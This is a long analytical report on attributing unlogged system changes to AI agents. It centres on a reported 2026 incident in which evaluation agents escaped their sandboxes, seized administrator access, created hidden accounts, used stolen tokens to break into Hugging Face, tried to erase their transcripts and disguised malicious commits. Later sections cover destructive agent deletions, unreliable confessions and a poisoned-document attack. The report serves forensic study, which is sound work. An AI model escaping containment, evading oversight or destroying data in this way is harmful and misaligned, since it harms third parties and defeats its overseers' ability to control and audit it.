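Identifying who made a change also doesn't establish whether the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* argues that checking a rule against a record can have three outcomes: compliance, violation or undecidable. If an agent needs a person's approval before deleting customer rows but the log has no field for approvals, whether it followed the rule is undecidable, however many deletions the log contains.

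### Testing attribution on a live server

None of these experiments tests a case like svc-build7, where several people and programs could have changed a live system and the agent's transcript is missing. Sunde and Dror's examiners looked for evidence on a disk. The judges in the failure-attribution tests had transcripts, and the hidden signals require text from agents with known keys. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its evidence doesn't include a complete audit of a deployed system, which would require a real deployment with known violations.

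A direct test could use many copies of one server. On each copy, the researchers would randomly choose an agent run, a duplicate of that run, the nightly job or an engineer to create the account, while the others carried on with their usual work. They would then delete the transcripts and give examiners and AI judges the snapshots and any remaining logs. On some copies, an intruder who isn't on the list of candidates should create the account, to test whether anyone notices.

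Each participant would give a probability for every candidate and for an unlisted cause. The researchers could then check whether attributions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and how often participants blamed an agent that had done nothing. They could also tell half of the participants beforehand that the operator suspects the agent, to measure how much this changes their answers.

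## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the closest real case to such a test, because investigators had a copy of a server that agents had been changing and the transcripts of most of those agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They escaped their isolated containers through OpenAI's internal package server, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR, whose team included Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published its account the same day. There is no known correct answer for the case, so readers can only check the two accounts against each other and against what Hugging Face saw.

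### The accounts found on 5 July

Responders had already linked agents to the package server on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a program scanning the research network. They traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

Late on 4 July, the server failed under the load of agent activity. The next day, responders found the unauthorised user, repositories and plugins. OpenAI later reported that on 26 June, about nine days before the discovery, agents had used a flaw in the server to obtain administrator rights, and an agent running an internal research model had then created the user.

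OpenAI's narrative mentions one user, but its table of events lists two, which agents created at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. One may have disappeared before 5 July, or OpenAI may have left it out of the narrative. Anyone cleaning up the server would need to know which explanation is right, since an overlooked administrator account could let the agents back in.

The names of the two users, karchive7dee-admin and minizfe78, may be a clue. KArchive and miniz are software libraries for handling compressed files, and METR found that a leading agent on the July message board had named itself after its ExploitGym task. Comparing the names with the tasks running on 26 June would show whether the earlier agents had done the same. A match would be evidence for agents over a human intruder, and might identify the runs.

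Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and started an empty replacement server on 6 July, so any messages that agents had left on the old board would survive only in the preserved storage. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had set up another board.

### What Hugging Face could see

The agents that attacked Hugging Face signed in with real users' access tokens, which they had found online. They also sent requests through a container they had taken over from a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing provider. An investigator who traced the activity only to an account or network address would have blamed a token's owner or Modal's customer, neither of whom was involved in the attack.

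According to METR, Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July and contacted Modal to have them removed from the container. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, still without knowing which model was involved.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI held transcripts of the attack.

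### Three matches on 20 July

The connection came from an unrelated alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with OpenAI's package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. Responders stopped the evaluation. While investigating, they also found a file that an earlier ExploitGym run had left on an outside storage platform, whose owner OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account there that agents had been using to store stolen data and attack tools.

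The stored files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Three things then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared there too.

OpenAI's wording becomes stronger as the matches accumulate. It first says its agents "may have been involved", then that the credentials make it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, and then describes the hostname and account as "further substantiating a connection". In the introduction, it calls the activity "likely related" to the compromise. Elsewhere it states without qualification that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets. The report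 was published five weeks later, so its wording may not reflect how confident the responders were on the day.

"Possible" is a fair description of what the credentials showed. On 10 July, an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. If the two replaced credentials were among these, two unrelated attackers might easily have had both. If they came from inside Hugging Face's servers, coincidence is much less likely, although agents had also copied some stolen secrets to public repositories. OpenAI doesn't specify where the two credentials came from, but it says Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking them. That is stronger evidence than their replacement alone, since companies often replace credentials as a precaution.

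The hostname of OpenAI's package server connected the attack to OpenAI itself, since an outside attacker would have little reason to use or mention that server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so an ordinary download might have left the same name in Hugging Face's logs. The match is strong evidence if the name appeared in the attacker's files or requests, and much weaker if it appeared only in general traffic.

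The outside account is the hardest to explain as a coincidence because it held material from attacks on both companies. Its credential was public, and agents had found it on 9 July in an archive of text people had posted online, so an unrelated attacker could have used the same account. But that attacker would also have had to attack Hugging Face during the same few days.

| Match | What it added | What could still explain it |
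|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Both companies were investigating the same stolen or exposed secrets | Two attackers who found the same public tokens |
| Package server's hostname | A connection to a server that OpenAI ran | Ordinary traffic from a customer |
| Outside storage account | A place where one attacker kept material from both companies | Two attackers using the same leaked credential |

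The account match and the credential match aren't independent, because OpenAI found the credentials inside the outside account. If two attackers sharing that account would also share its files half the time, the credential match only doubles the weight of the account match.

Even together, the matches mainly connect the attack to OpenAI's infrastructure. A human intruder who had taken over the package server could have left the same hostname, files and outside account. Investigators needed the transcripts to show that agents were responsible. METR concluded from the transcripts that about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

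The transcripts also agree with an event that Hugging Face controlled. When Hugging Face revoked the intruders' access on 13 July, agents that were still running found that their credentials had stopped working. The times in METR's and OpenAI's reports also agree closely. METR dates the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server to about 16:00 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI dates it to 16:07. But this agreement is weaker corroboration, because METR took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, so its times may not be fully independent.

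### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the attack they contained, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had posted them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR found the senders of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found the senders of six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and found the senders of 25% of those. Allowing for senders that the search had missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

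OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing METR's total to about 1,300. The 1,196 came from a simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board's location and the prefix that agents gave their messages. METR drew a new sample of 100 messages from those dates, leaving out files. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message, and tried other methods if that search failed.

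| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for an unknown reason | 1 |
| Found an agent that likely wrote a script that posted the message, but not when the script posted it | 1 |
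| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. METR writes that it identified an agent but no action for six messages, while the table lists seven. METR may have counted one message twice. A background program posted one of the three messages that appeared after a transcript had ended, so that message would also fit the row about a script.

By METR's count in the text, seven messages had no recorded action, which makes them unlogged changes. METR attributed six of them to agents from other evidence, such as the name in the message and its subject. The evidence was unusually direct for the two messages lost in resets, because the agent that sent both later noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it had written but did not remember sending.

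Any agent could post on the board under any name, so the names were not fully reliable. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Each posted a public key, which others could use to check that later messages came from the holder of the matching private key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of those on the board. A valid signature still didn't prove which run had posted the key.

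METR could trace nearly all messages to their authors, and found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. To learn how far to trust the six assignments made without a recorded action, investigators could also hide the tool calls for the 93 fully traced messages, assign an author to each from its name and subject alone, and count the errors.

METR concluded from the test that agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is based on the 99 of 100 sampled messages with an identified agent, and the second on the 93 with an identified action. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 94.6% to nearly 100% for the first figure and about 86% to 97% for the second, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support.

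The test also measures only messages on one board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without looking at the board would appear in neither the messages nor the transcripts. Agents communicated elsewhere too, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of their unauthorised communication through the package server. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

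Most unlogged changes are also harder to trace than these messages, which usually contained the author's chosen name and details of its work.

### Erased periods and missing endings

METR estimates that container resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Its first calculation gave 7.5%, which it considers too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The resets came in waves, and the two largest were late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around when agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The share of activity lost around that time could therefore be much higher than the average.

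Agents found a way to time some resets from outside the affected container. One set up a program that posted regular messages to the board, so the last message before a gap showed roughly when the reset happened. An operator could do the same by sending regular signals from each container to a separate machine.

Some transcripts also ended too early. The three sampled messages in this group appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them ended. In the last case, METR found the command that had started the background program but couldn't tell whether the agent was still running when the message appeared.

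Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the runs ended them, but it doesn't know what, and it did not examine the ends of these agents' transcripts.

METR's first search for deception had also missed the false entries that it later found in about 7% of the transcripts.

### Rebuilding the times of actions

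The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but not for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, METR would place step 110 at 14:05. This method assumes that every step took the same amount of time, which is false when one command runs for most of the ten minutes.

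To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test over-represented parts of the transcripts with many known times, because METR could only hide a time where others were nearby.

OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions. METR had read the times of ten of these directly from the transcript, and they were right to within seconds. It had estimated the other ten, and those were right to within a few minutes. Ten accurate estimates are reassuring, but at the usual 95% confidence limit, as many as a quarter of such estimates could still be badly wrong. The times are accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but not always which of two agents acted first.

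### A copy made after the agents had control

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR notes that agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, so they might have edited or deleted messages before then. They probably had about a week to do so, rather than a day, because OpenAI's table dates a forged administrator credential to 08:46 UTC on 13 July.

METR doubts that agents had much reason to edit or delete messages, and it saw some try but none succeed. However, it had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when deletion would have been easier. The message-sampling test can't show whether agents deleted messages in those days, because METR could only sample messages that survived.

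The responders also changed the server. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI says models created. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI made the copy before or after this work.

### AI analysts that made mistakes

METR could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days at OpenAI's offices, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. It spent about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

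METR caught several errors. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In another case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. An analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

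GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Undetected lying matters less for the 93 messages traced to a tool call, because a person can compare each message with the command. The other six assignments depend more on the analysts' judgement, as do summaries of why agents acted as they did.

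### What "no evidence" can mean

Both reports contain statements that investigators found no evidence of something. The value of such a statement, like that of a missing trace, depends on whether the available records would have shown the thing if it had happened.

On 9 July, agents began trying to replace a trusted container image (the saved file from which a machine starts a container) with their own. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had placed their image in the package server's cache under the trusted image's name, but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image."

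Two kinds of record could have shown this. The package server might have logged each download, and the machines that start containers might have recorded which image they used. Either record would need to include each image's hash, because the substitute had the same name as the original but would have a different hash. It would also need to cover the whole period until responders removed the substitute. The machines' records would be more trustworthy than the server's, since agents later gained administrator rights over the server. OpenAI doesn't specify which records it searched or what period they covered.

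Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine ran the substitute. If the records would show such a run 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would show it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 15%. In either case, the investigator could truthfully report finding no evidence.

METR's observations provide some separate evidence that the agents did not get the evaluation to load their modified software. The agents discussed this goal openly on the board, and METR never saw them succeed. If an agent had noticed a success, it would probably have mentioned it in a message. But the agents might never have known if an unrelated machine had downloaded the image by accident.

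Agents tried to trigger container resets to remove parts of their transcripts, and METR found no successful attempt by 13 July. A successful reset could have deleted the record of the attempt that caused it, so the transcripts alone can't rule one out. METR therefore relies partly on the board, where agents had reported a long series of failures.

A negative finding is more useful when it comes from whoever holds the relevant records. Modal, which could check its own platform, confirmed that the attack had not compromised it. OpenAI says it has no evidence of wider harm to Organization 1, but this is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't mention whether it saw that company's internal logs.

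A claim can also be unclear about what counts as a connection. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the July attack with an episode on 26 May, when agents in another research workload used exposed Hugging Face tokens. Shared credentials or files would have shown a direct connection, but there would be no matching files if the connection were indirect, with a model learning in training to look for shortcuts such as exposed tokens. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that this kind of behaviour increased during training runs that contributed to the internal model.

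### Questions outside METR's investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, and whether agents had attacked other targets for unrelated reasons. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

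OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed the number of resets and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that, apart from omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

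METR also depended on OpenAI for its data. It could request records but not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

These limits matter most for the changes responders found on OpenAI's own server. METR read one transcript from before 6 July, from the agent believed to be the first to gain administrator access, and none from the 19 July attacks. Its evidence that agents attacked Hugging Face is strong, but it did not independently establish who created the unauthorised user found on 5 July or the 22 administrator accounts removed on 20 July. Outsiders have only OpenAI's attribution for these changes and lack the records to test it.

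## Other agent incidents and the agent's own account as evidence

Few investigators have 1,300 transcripts to search, as METR did, and many have only a chat with the agent, a company statement or an empty folder. The table compares the evidence for five incidents.

| Incident | What changed | Records | Basis for blaming an agent | What people disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database lost its contents | Chat with the agent, company backups | The agent's admission and the company's response | Whether the data was recoverable |
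| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A folder of project files emptied | Session transcript | Commands in the transcript and the agent's admission | How the files were lost |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A cost-reporting service failed | Unpublished internal report | Four unnamed people | Whether AI was at fault |
| Cursor, 2026 | A Mac folder emptied twice | None made public | An agent was in use both times | The user also suspected the operating system |
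| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | An agent tried to add malicious code to a project | Network monitoring | Unusual traffic from the test system | No known dispute |

The British case was the easiest to attribute because staff noticed it as it happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an agent in one of the institute's evaluations tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour. The maintainer would have found the code much harder to trace because the contributors appeared to be people.

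### Folders that emptied while an agent was in use

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found files missing before anyone knew the cause. The user's post on Cursor's support forum, *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, reports that a code repository disappeared along with everything else in its parent folder. The user downloaded the repository again and asked Cursor to fix a build problem, and soon afterwards the same folder was emptied again. The user suspected either a clean-up command from the agent or a fault in macOS, such as in its file indexing.

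Cursor's support staff first asked which agent had been running. The user had mentioned Claude Code, a separate Anthropic program that runs outside Cursor's safety controls. The staff also asked whether Cursor's agent could run commands without confirmation. If not, it could have run a deletion command only with the user's approval. They also requested the session's request ID, which could help the company find the session.

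The files weren't in the Trash, which is consistent with a shell deletion command, but other programs can also delete files without using the Trash. Cursor's deletion protection wouldn't rule out the agent, because it covers the editor's own tools and not shell commands.

Two losses during agent sessions are weaker evidence against the agent the more often the user works with one. Suppose an agent is running 80% of the time the Mac is in use. An operating system fault that struck twice at random during use would coincide with an agent session both times in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). Even if an agent's own deletions always happened during a session, this timing would be only about 1.6 times more likely if the agent caused the losses than if the fault did.

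Other Mac users describe similar losses. In *Cursor deletes files and folders from my Mac, including app settings*, the editor's colour theme reverted to the default just after the user launched an agent. The Mac then reported that its keychain, where it stores passwords, was inaccessible, and all the user's folders disappeared. The user says the agent had issued no specific commands. *Critical* (2026) describes two losses, on 29 July and 3 August. In that report, the user had just accepted the Mac's prompt to reset a missing keychain.

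The reset could be a rival cause, but the missing keychain could also be an early symptom of the deletion. A Mac keeps a user's settings and keychain in the same home folder as their documents. A command deleting the whole home folder could therefore remove the theme and the keychain moments before the visible folders. To find out, an investigator would compare the time of the first keychain error with the times of the earliest deletions.

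### The file that should have survived in the Gemini CLI case

Gemini CLI is a command-line agent from Google. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to Slashdot, he couldn't find the new folder on his desktop, and after several failed searches, the agent told him the files were gone.

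According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The Windows move command can also rename files, and if the destination folder doesn't exist, it may treat the folder's name as the file's new name. The first file would then become "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would overwrite the one before it, leaving only the last.

If this is what happened, there should be one surviving file on the desktop, with the name of the missing folder and the contents of the last file moved. Some subfolders should also have survived in their original location. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a commenter notes that the agent's first move command applied only to files, so the agent then tried to move the subfolders separately. Windows doesn't normally let a folder replace a file, so those moves should have failed.

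The final state doesn't fit either prediction well. The same commenter points out that the session's output lists no such file on the desktop, and the agent reported that the original folder was empty. Slashdot's summary of Gupta's post and an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, both say that the last file survived. But the summary's claim is deduced from how the moves supposedly worked, so it doesn't establish that Gupta found the file.

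Other commenters gave different explanations of how the same command behaves, and the agent offered its own theory. Each theory predicts a different final state.

| What the moves did | Original folder afterwards | Desktop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each file overwrote the one before (Gupta) | Subfolders remain | One file named after the missing folder |
| Windows refused to give several files one name | Everything remains | Nothing new |
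| Windows created the missing folder | Empty | A new folder with all the files |
| The agent's software deleted files it couldn't move outside the project | Empty, if it also deleted the subfolders | Nothing new |
| The files went to an unknown location (the agent) | Empty | Nothing new |
| **Reported final state** | **Empty** | **Nothing new** |

Only the last two theories match the reported state. The first is one commenter's guess, and nobody showed that the software behaves this way. The second is easy to check by searching the whole disk for the names of the lost files. The difference matters to Gupta because he might be able to recover his files if they only went to the wrong place.

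An investigator could also settle the dispute over the command by running it on a few test files in the same command shell. The shell matters because the AI Incident Database refers to a PowerShell session, and PowerShell's version of the command differs from the one in the older Windows command prompt. Testing is especially important for Gupta's explanation because, in a passage that one commenter quotes, he says he has "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and wrote his analysis with the help of AI.

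### What a confession adds

The agent's message to Gupta reads like a full confession, with references to "gross incompetence" and "an unacceptable, irreversible failure". But the agent also wrote that the folder command "likely failed silently" and that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. It therefore had evidence only that it couldn't see the files, not that they no longer existed.

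The Replit case shows that an agent's confession can be partly wrong. Replit is a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin's database disappeared during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. When he questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked when database queries returned nothing and had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

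The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his 19 July post, quoted in an AI Incident Database report. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and said the company had backups and a one-click restore. He didn't blame another cause, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

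Investigators should check each part of such a confession separately. A transcript or database log could confirm that the agent ran the commands. Trying the rollback could show whether the data was recoverable, but an investigator should copy the damaged system first because restoring it may overwrite evidence. "Panicking" is much harder to test and may only be the kind of explanation a person would give. The empty queries would be worth checking whether or not they led to anything like panic.

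How much an admission counts depends on how often an agent admits to things it didn't do. Suppose an agent confesses in 95% of cases where it deleted the files and, because the user's question sounds like an accusation, in 50% of cases where something else did. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. If the investigator initially thought there was a 20% chance that the agent was responsible, the confession would raise that to only about 32%.

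A commenter in the Gemini discussion suggests measuring false confessions by giving a model an invented session and asking why it took the actions in it. The commenter says the model will explain actions it never took. This claim is anecdotal, but researchers could run the test many times, with accusing and neutral questions, and count the false admissions. They should also include sessions in which a different program deleted the files, since an invented transcript that already blames the agent makes a confession more likely.

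A denial can be just as unreliable. In the July 2026 attack, container resets left one agent with no memory of messages it had posted. A model may deny an action simply because the text it receives no longer includes that action.

### Using the account to find other evidence

Another commenter objects to asking agents for explanations, arguing that a model has no insight into why it acted and can only imitate the answer a person might give. A third replies that the model can still read the text of its session, which may be very long or partly hidden from the user. This commenter has seen agents overlook a failed command or receive only part of a command's output. A model that rereads the session may point out such an error.

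The reply is persuasive if the investigator uses the agent's answer only to decide where to look. Given Gemini's statement that the folder command probably failed, she can look for that command's result in the transcript. She can use Replit's admission to choose which hours of the database log to read first. A lead that takes five minutes to check can be worth following even when most such leads are wrong.

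An investigator who reads the agent's account may look only in the places it mentions. A dramatic confession could also bias her, as background information biased the examiners in Sunde and Dror's study, so she should list the traces and candidate causes before reading it. She should also record which evidence she found because of the account, since agreement between the two may partly reflect where she looked.

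### Amazon and the misconfigured role

An investigator who knows that an agent made a change may still have to decide who is accountable for it. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

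In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the incident affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

Both accounts can be right about what happened. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that the deletion was possible because a role (a set of permissions) was too broad, and calls this "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool". According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, an employee quoted by the Financial Times also put some responsibility on people, saying the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention".

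If the deletion needed both the broad role and the agent's decision, both were causes. "Not AI" would then be too strong a description of the cause, even if Amazon is right that its engineers were at fault.

The claim that any tool could have done the same also leaves out how likely the deletion was. Suppose engineers with this role would delete the environment once in 200 repairs and the agent would do so once in 10. The misconfigured role would be necessary in either case, but using the agent would make the deletion 20 times as likely. Only Amazon has the records needed to estimate the real rates.

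TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report, so outsiders can't check the reported sequence of events either. The four sources may also be less independent than they seem. If they all learned of the deletion from that report, their agreement doesn't show that four people saw the agent act.

The second disagreement is about whether another incident happened. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools, while Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". That denial is limited to AWS, so a second event could still have affected another part of Amazon.

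In March 2026, Fortune (2026) cited another Financial Times report, about a mandatory meeting on outages in Amazon's shopping business. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. The phrase could cover code that an AI tool wrote and an engineer reviewed and released, in which case the engineer carried out the change even if the tool introduced the fault.

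GeekWire describes the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. An incident report can name the program that issued the command, the person who gave it permission and whoever decided that nobody needed to review it, rather than choosing one of them. Since the incident, Amazon has required peer review for production access. If it keeps records of those reviews, future investigators should at least be able to see who approved the access.

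### A planted document mistaken for a faulty model

An investigator can also identify the right agent and still misunderstand why it acted. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three agents that wrote reports together and shared a searchable document store. The researchers added a document that looked like company policy but led the agents to include forbidden details, such as customer numbers, in their reports. Anyone with permission to upload documents could do this without changing the model.

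A company could correctly trace such a report to the agents that wrote it. If the company then assumed that the model was faulty and retrained it, the document would remain in the store and could cause the same violation again.

Ahad and colleagues applied three attribution methods from the Who&When benchmark to 64 failures caused by planted documents. The first method attributed 32 failures to the document store and 32 to the model. The second attributed all 64 to the model, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous, so half of the verdicts across the three methods were against the model. The abstract reports only the second result, as proof that "the attribution system" always attributed the failures to the model.

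The test also included no failures that the model had caused. A method that always blames the model would get every such failure right, but its answer would be useless to an investigator because it would be the same when the model was not at fault. The first method is only slightly more useful. It wrongly blamed the model half the time, so even if it caught every failure the model did cause, a finding against the model would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.

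The agents' written reasoning was a better guide. In 59 of 65 tests, the main model cited the planted document in its reasoning as its authority for including the forbidden detail. In the other six, it included the detail without mentioning the document. The model wrote this reasoning before the report, whereas the confessions to Gupta and Lemkin came after the damage.

The document looked like an ordinary policy, so citing it was a natural part of the task, and the 91% isn't a general accuracy rate for reasoning records. Ahad and colleagues also don't report how often the agents cited documents that had no effect on what they wrote. If the agents cited every document they retrieved, a citation would show only that the agent had read it.

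Four safety filters checked the agents' final reports but not their reasoning. According to the abstract, none of the filters detected anything, but the detailed results show that one flagged 20% of the reports and another flagged 30%. An operator running all four might therefore have had some warning.

The paper's most reliable method was an experiment in which the researchers removed one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and ran the agents again. If the violation stopped, they named the removed document as the cause. This method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and did not blame any document in the 14 harmless cases. With so few harmless cases, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 19% (95% confidence limit).

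In the three cases the removal test missed, one model kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in the store. If the remaining text is enough to cause a violation, removing one document won't stop it, so a violation that continues after the removal doesn't rule out the document as a cause.

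An investigator could need far fewer of these tests if she read the agents' reasoning. The store held 90 ordinary documents and the planted one. If she removed them in random order, she would need an average of 46 tests to reach the planted document, but if the agents named it in their reasoning, she could test it first.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a planted document from a faulty model. The proof compares the logs the two would produce, so it doesn't rule out distinguishing them with an experiment that changes the store. Their own tests did this by running the same agents with and without each document. On average, adding the document increased the share of outputs with forbidden details by 69 percentage points for the main model and by 51 to 64 points for four others. These documents were chosen partly because they affected the main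 model, so the averages don't show how often a random planted document would work.

To repeat such an experiment after an incident, the investigator needs a dated copy of the store, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping.

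## Missing records in earlier software, vehicle and aircraft investigations

Before AI agents existed, investigators had to explain unrecorded changes to computer systems. In five cases, they drew conclusions from a wrong total, a fault nobody could reproduce, or data that a company couldn't find. Three cases involved vehicles and one involved an election. In the fifth, the British Post Office prosecuted people over losses that its own software may have created.

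### A surplus of 4,096 votes in Schaerbeek

On the night of 18 May 2003, election results in Schaerbeek, part of Brussels, showed one candidate with more personal votes than the candidate's party list had in total, which was impossible. The Collège d'experts, a panel appointed by Belgium's parliaments to monitor electronic voting, investigated and described its findings in *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003).

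Voters had recorded their choices on magnetic cards, which they put into an electronic ballot box. The next day, investigators traced the problem to one polling station and recounted its cards. The error disappeared, and the two counts differed by exactly 4,096 votes.

No record showed what had changed the vote count, so the main clue was the size of the change. A computer stores a count as a row of binary digits, or bits, each worth twice as much as the one before. The thirteenth bit is worth 4,096, so changing it from 0 to 1 adds exactly 4,096 votes.

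The experts read the program to see when this could have happened. The program set every candidate's counter to zero in the morning and kept a copy of each card in memory during the day. When the polling station closed, the program went through the copies and increased the counters. If the thirteenth bit flipped while the counter was at zero, the program would have added the real votes to a starting count of 4,096. A flipped bit in the copy of a card is a poor explanation, because it would affect only one voter's choice.

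The surplus of 4,096 is a power of two, which is evidence for a flipped bit over an ordinary counting error. A single bit that changes from 0 to 1 always adds a power of two. If a counting error were equally likely to produce any surplus from 1 to 10,000, it would produce a power of two about 0.14% of the time, because only 14 of those numbers are powers of two. Under that assumption, the likelihood ratio is about 700 in favour of the flipped bit. The ratio doesn't help to distinguish a random flip from a programming mistake that set the wrong bit, since both would add 4,096.

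The experts therefore had to rule out a programming mistake separately. They found no instruction in the source code that could have caused the error. The program in the polling stations they had visited on election day also matched the version they had checked. They tested the computer's memory, closed the polling station again and simulated votes for the candidate, but could not reproduce the error. They concluded that a random flip was "very probably" the cause, without naming a cosmic ray or anything else that might have flipped the bit.

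Failing to reproduce the error is only weak evidence that a random bit flip caused it, because other rare faults are also hard to reproduce.

The Collège d'experts also thought the incident was very probably isolated. That is harder to accept, because people noticed the error only because it was so large. If a list had 3,000 votes and a candidate on it had 300, an extra 4,096 votes would give the candidate 4,396, which is impossible because it exceeds the list's total. An extra 2,048 would give 2,348, which might have gone unnoticed. The program had no second count to catch such an error. Recounting the cards from other polling stations would have been a better test of whether the incident was isolated.

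### The sensor unit on Qantas flight 72

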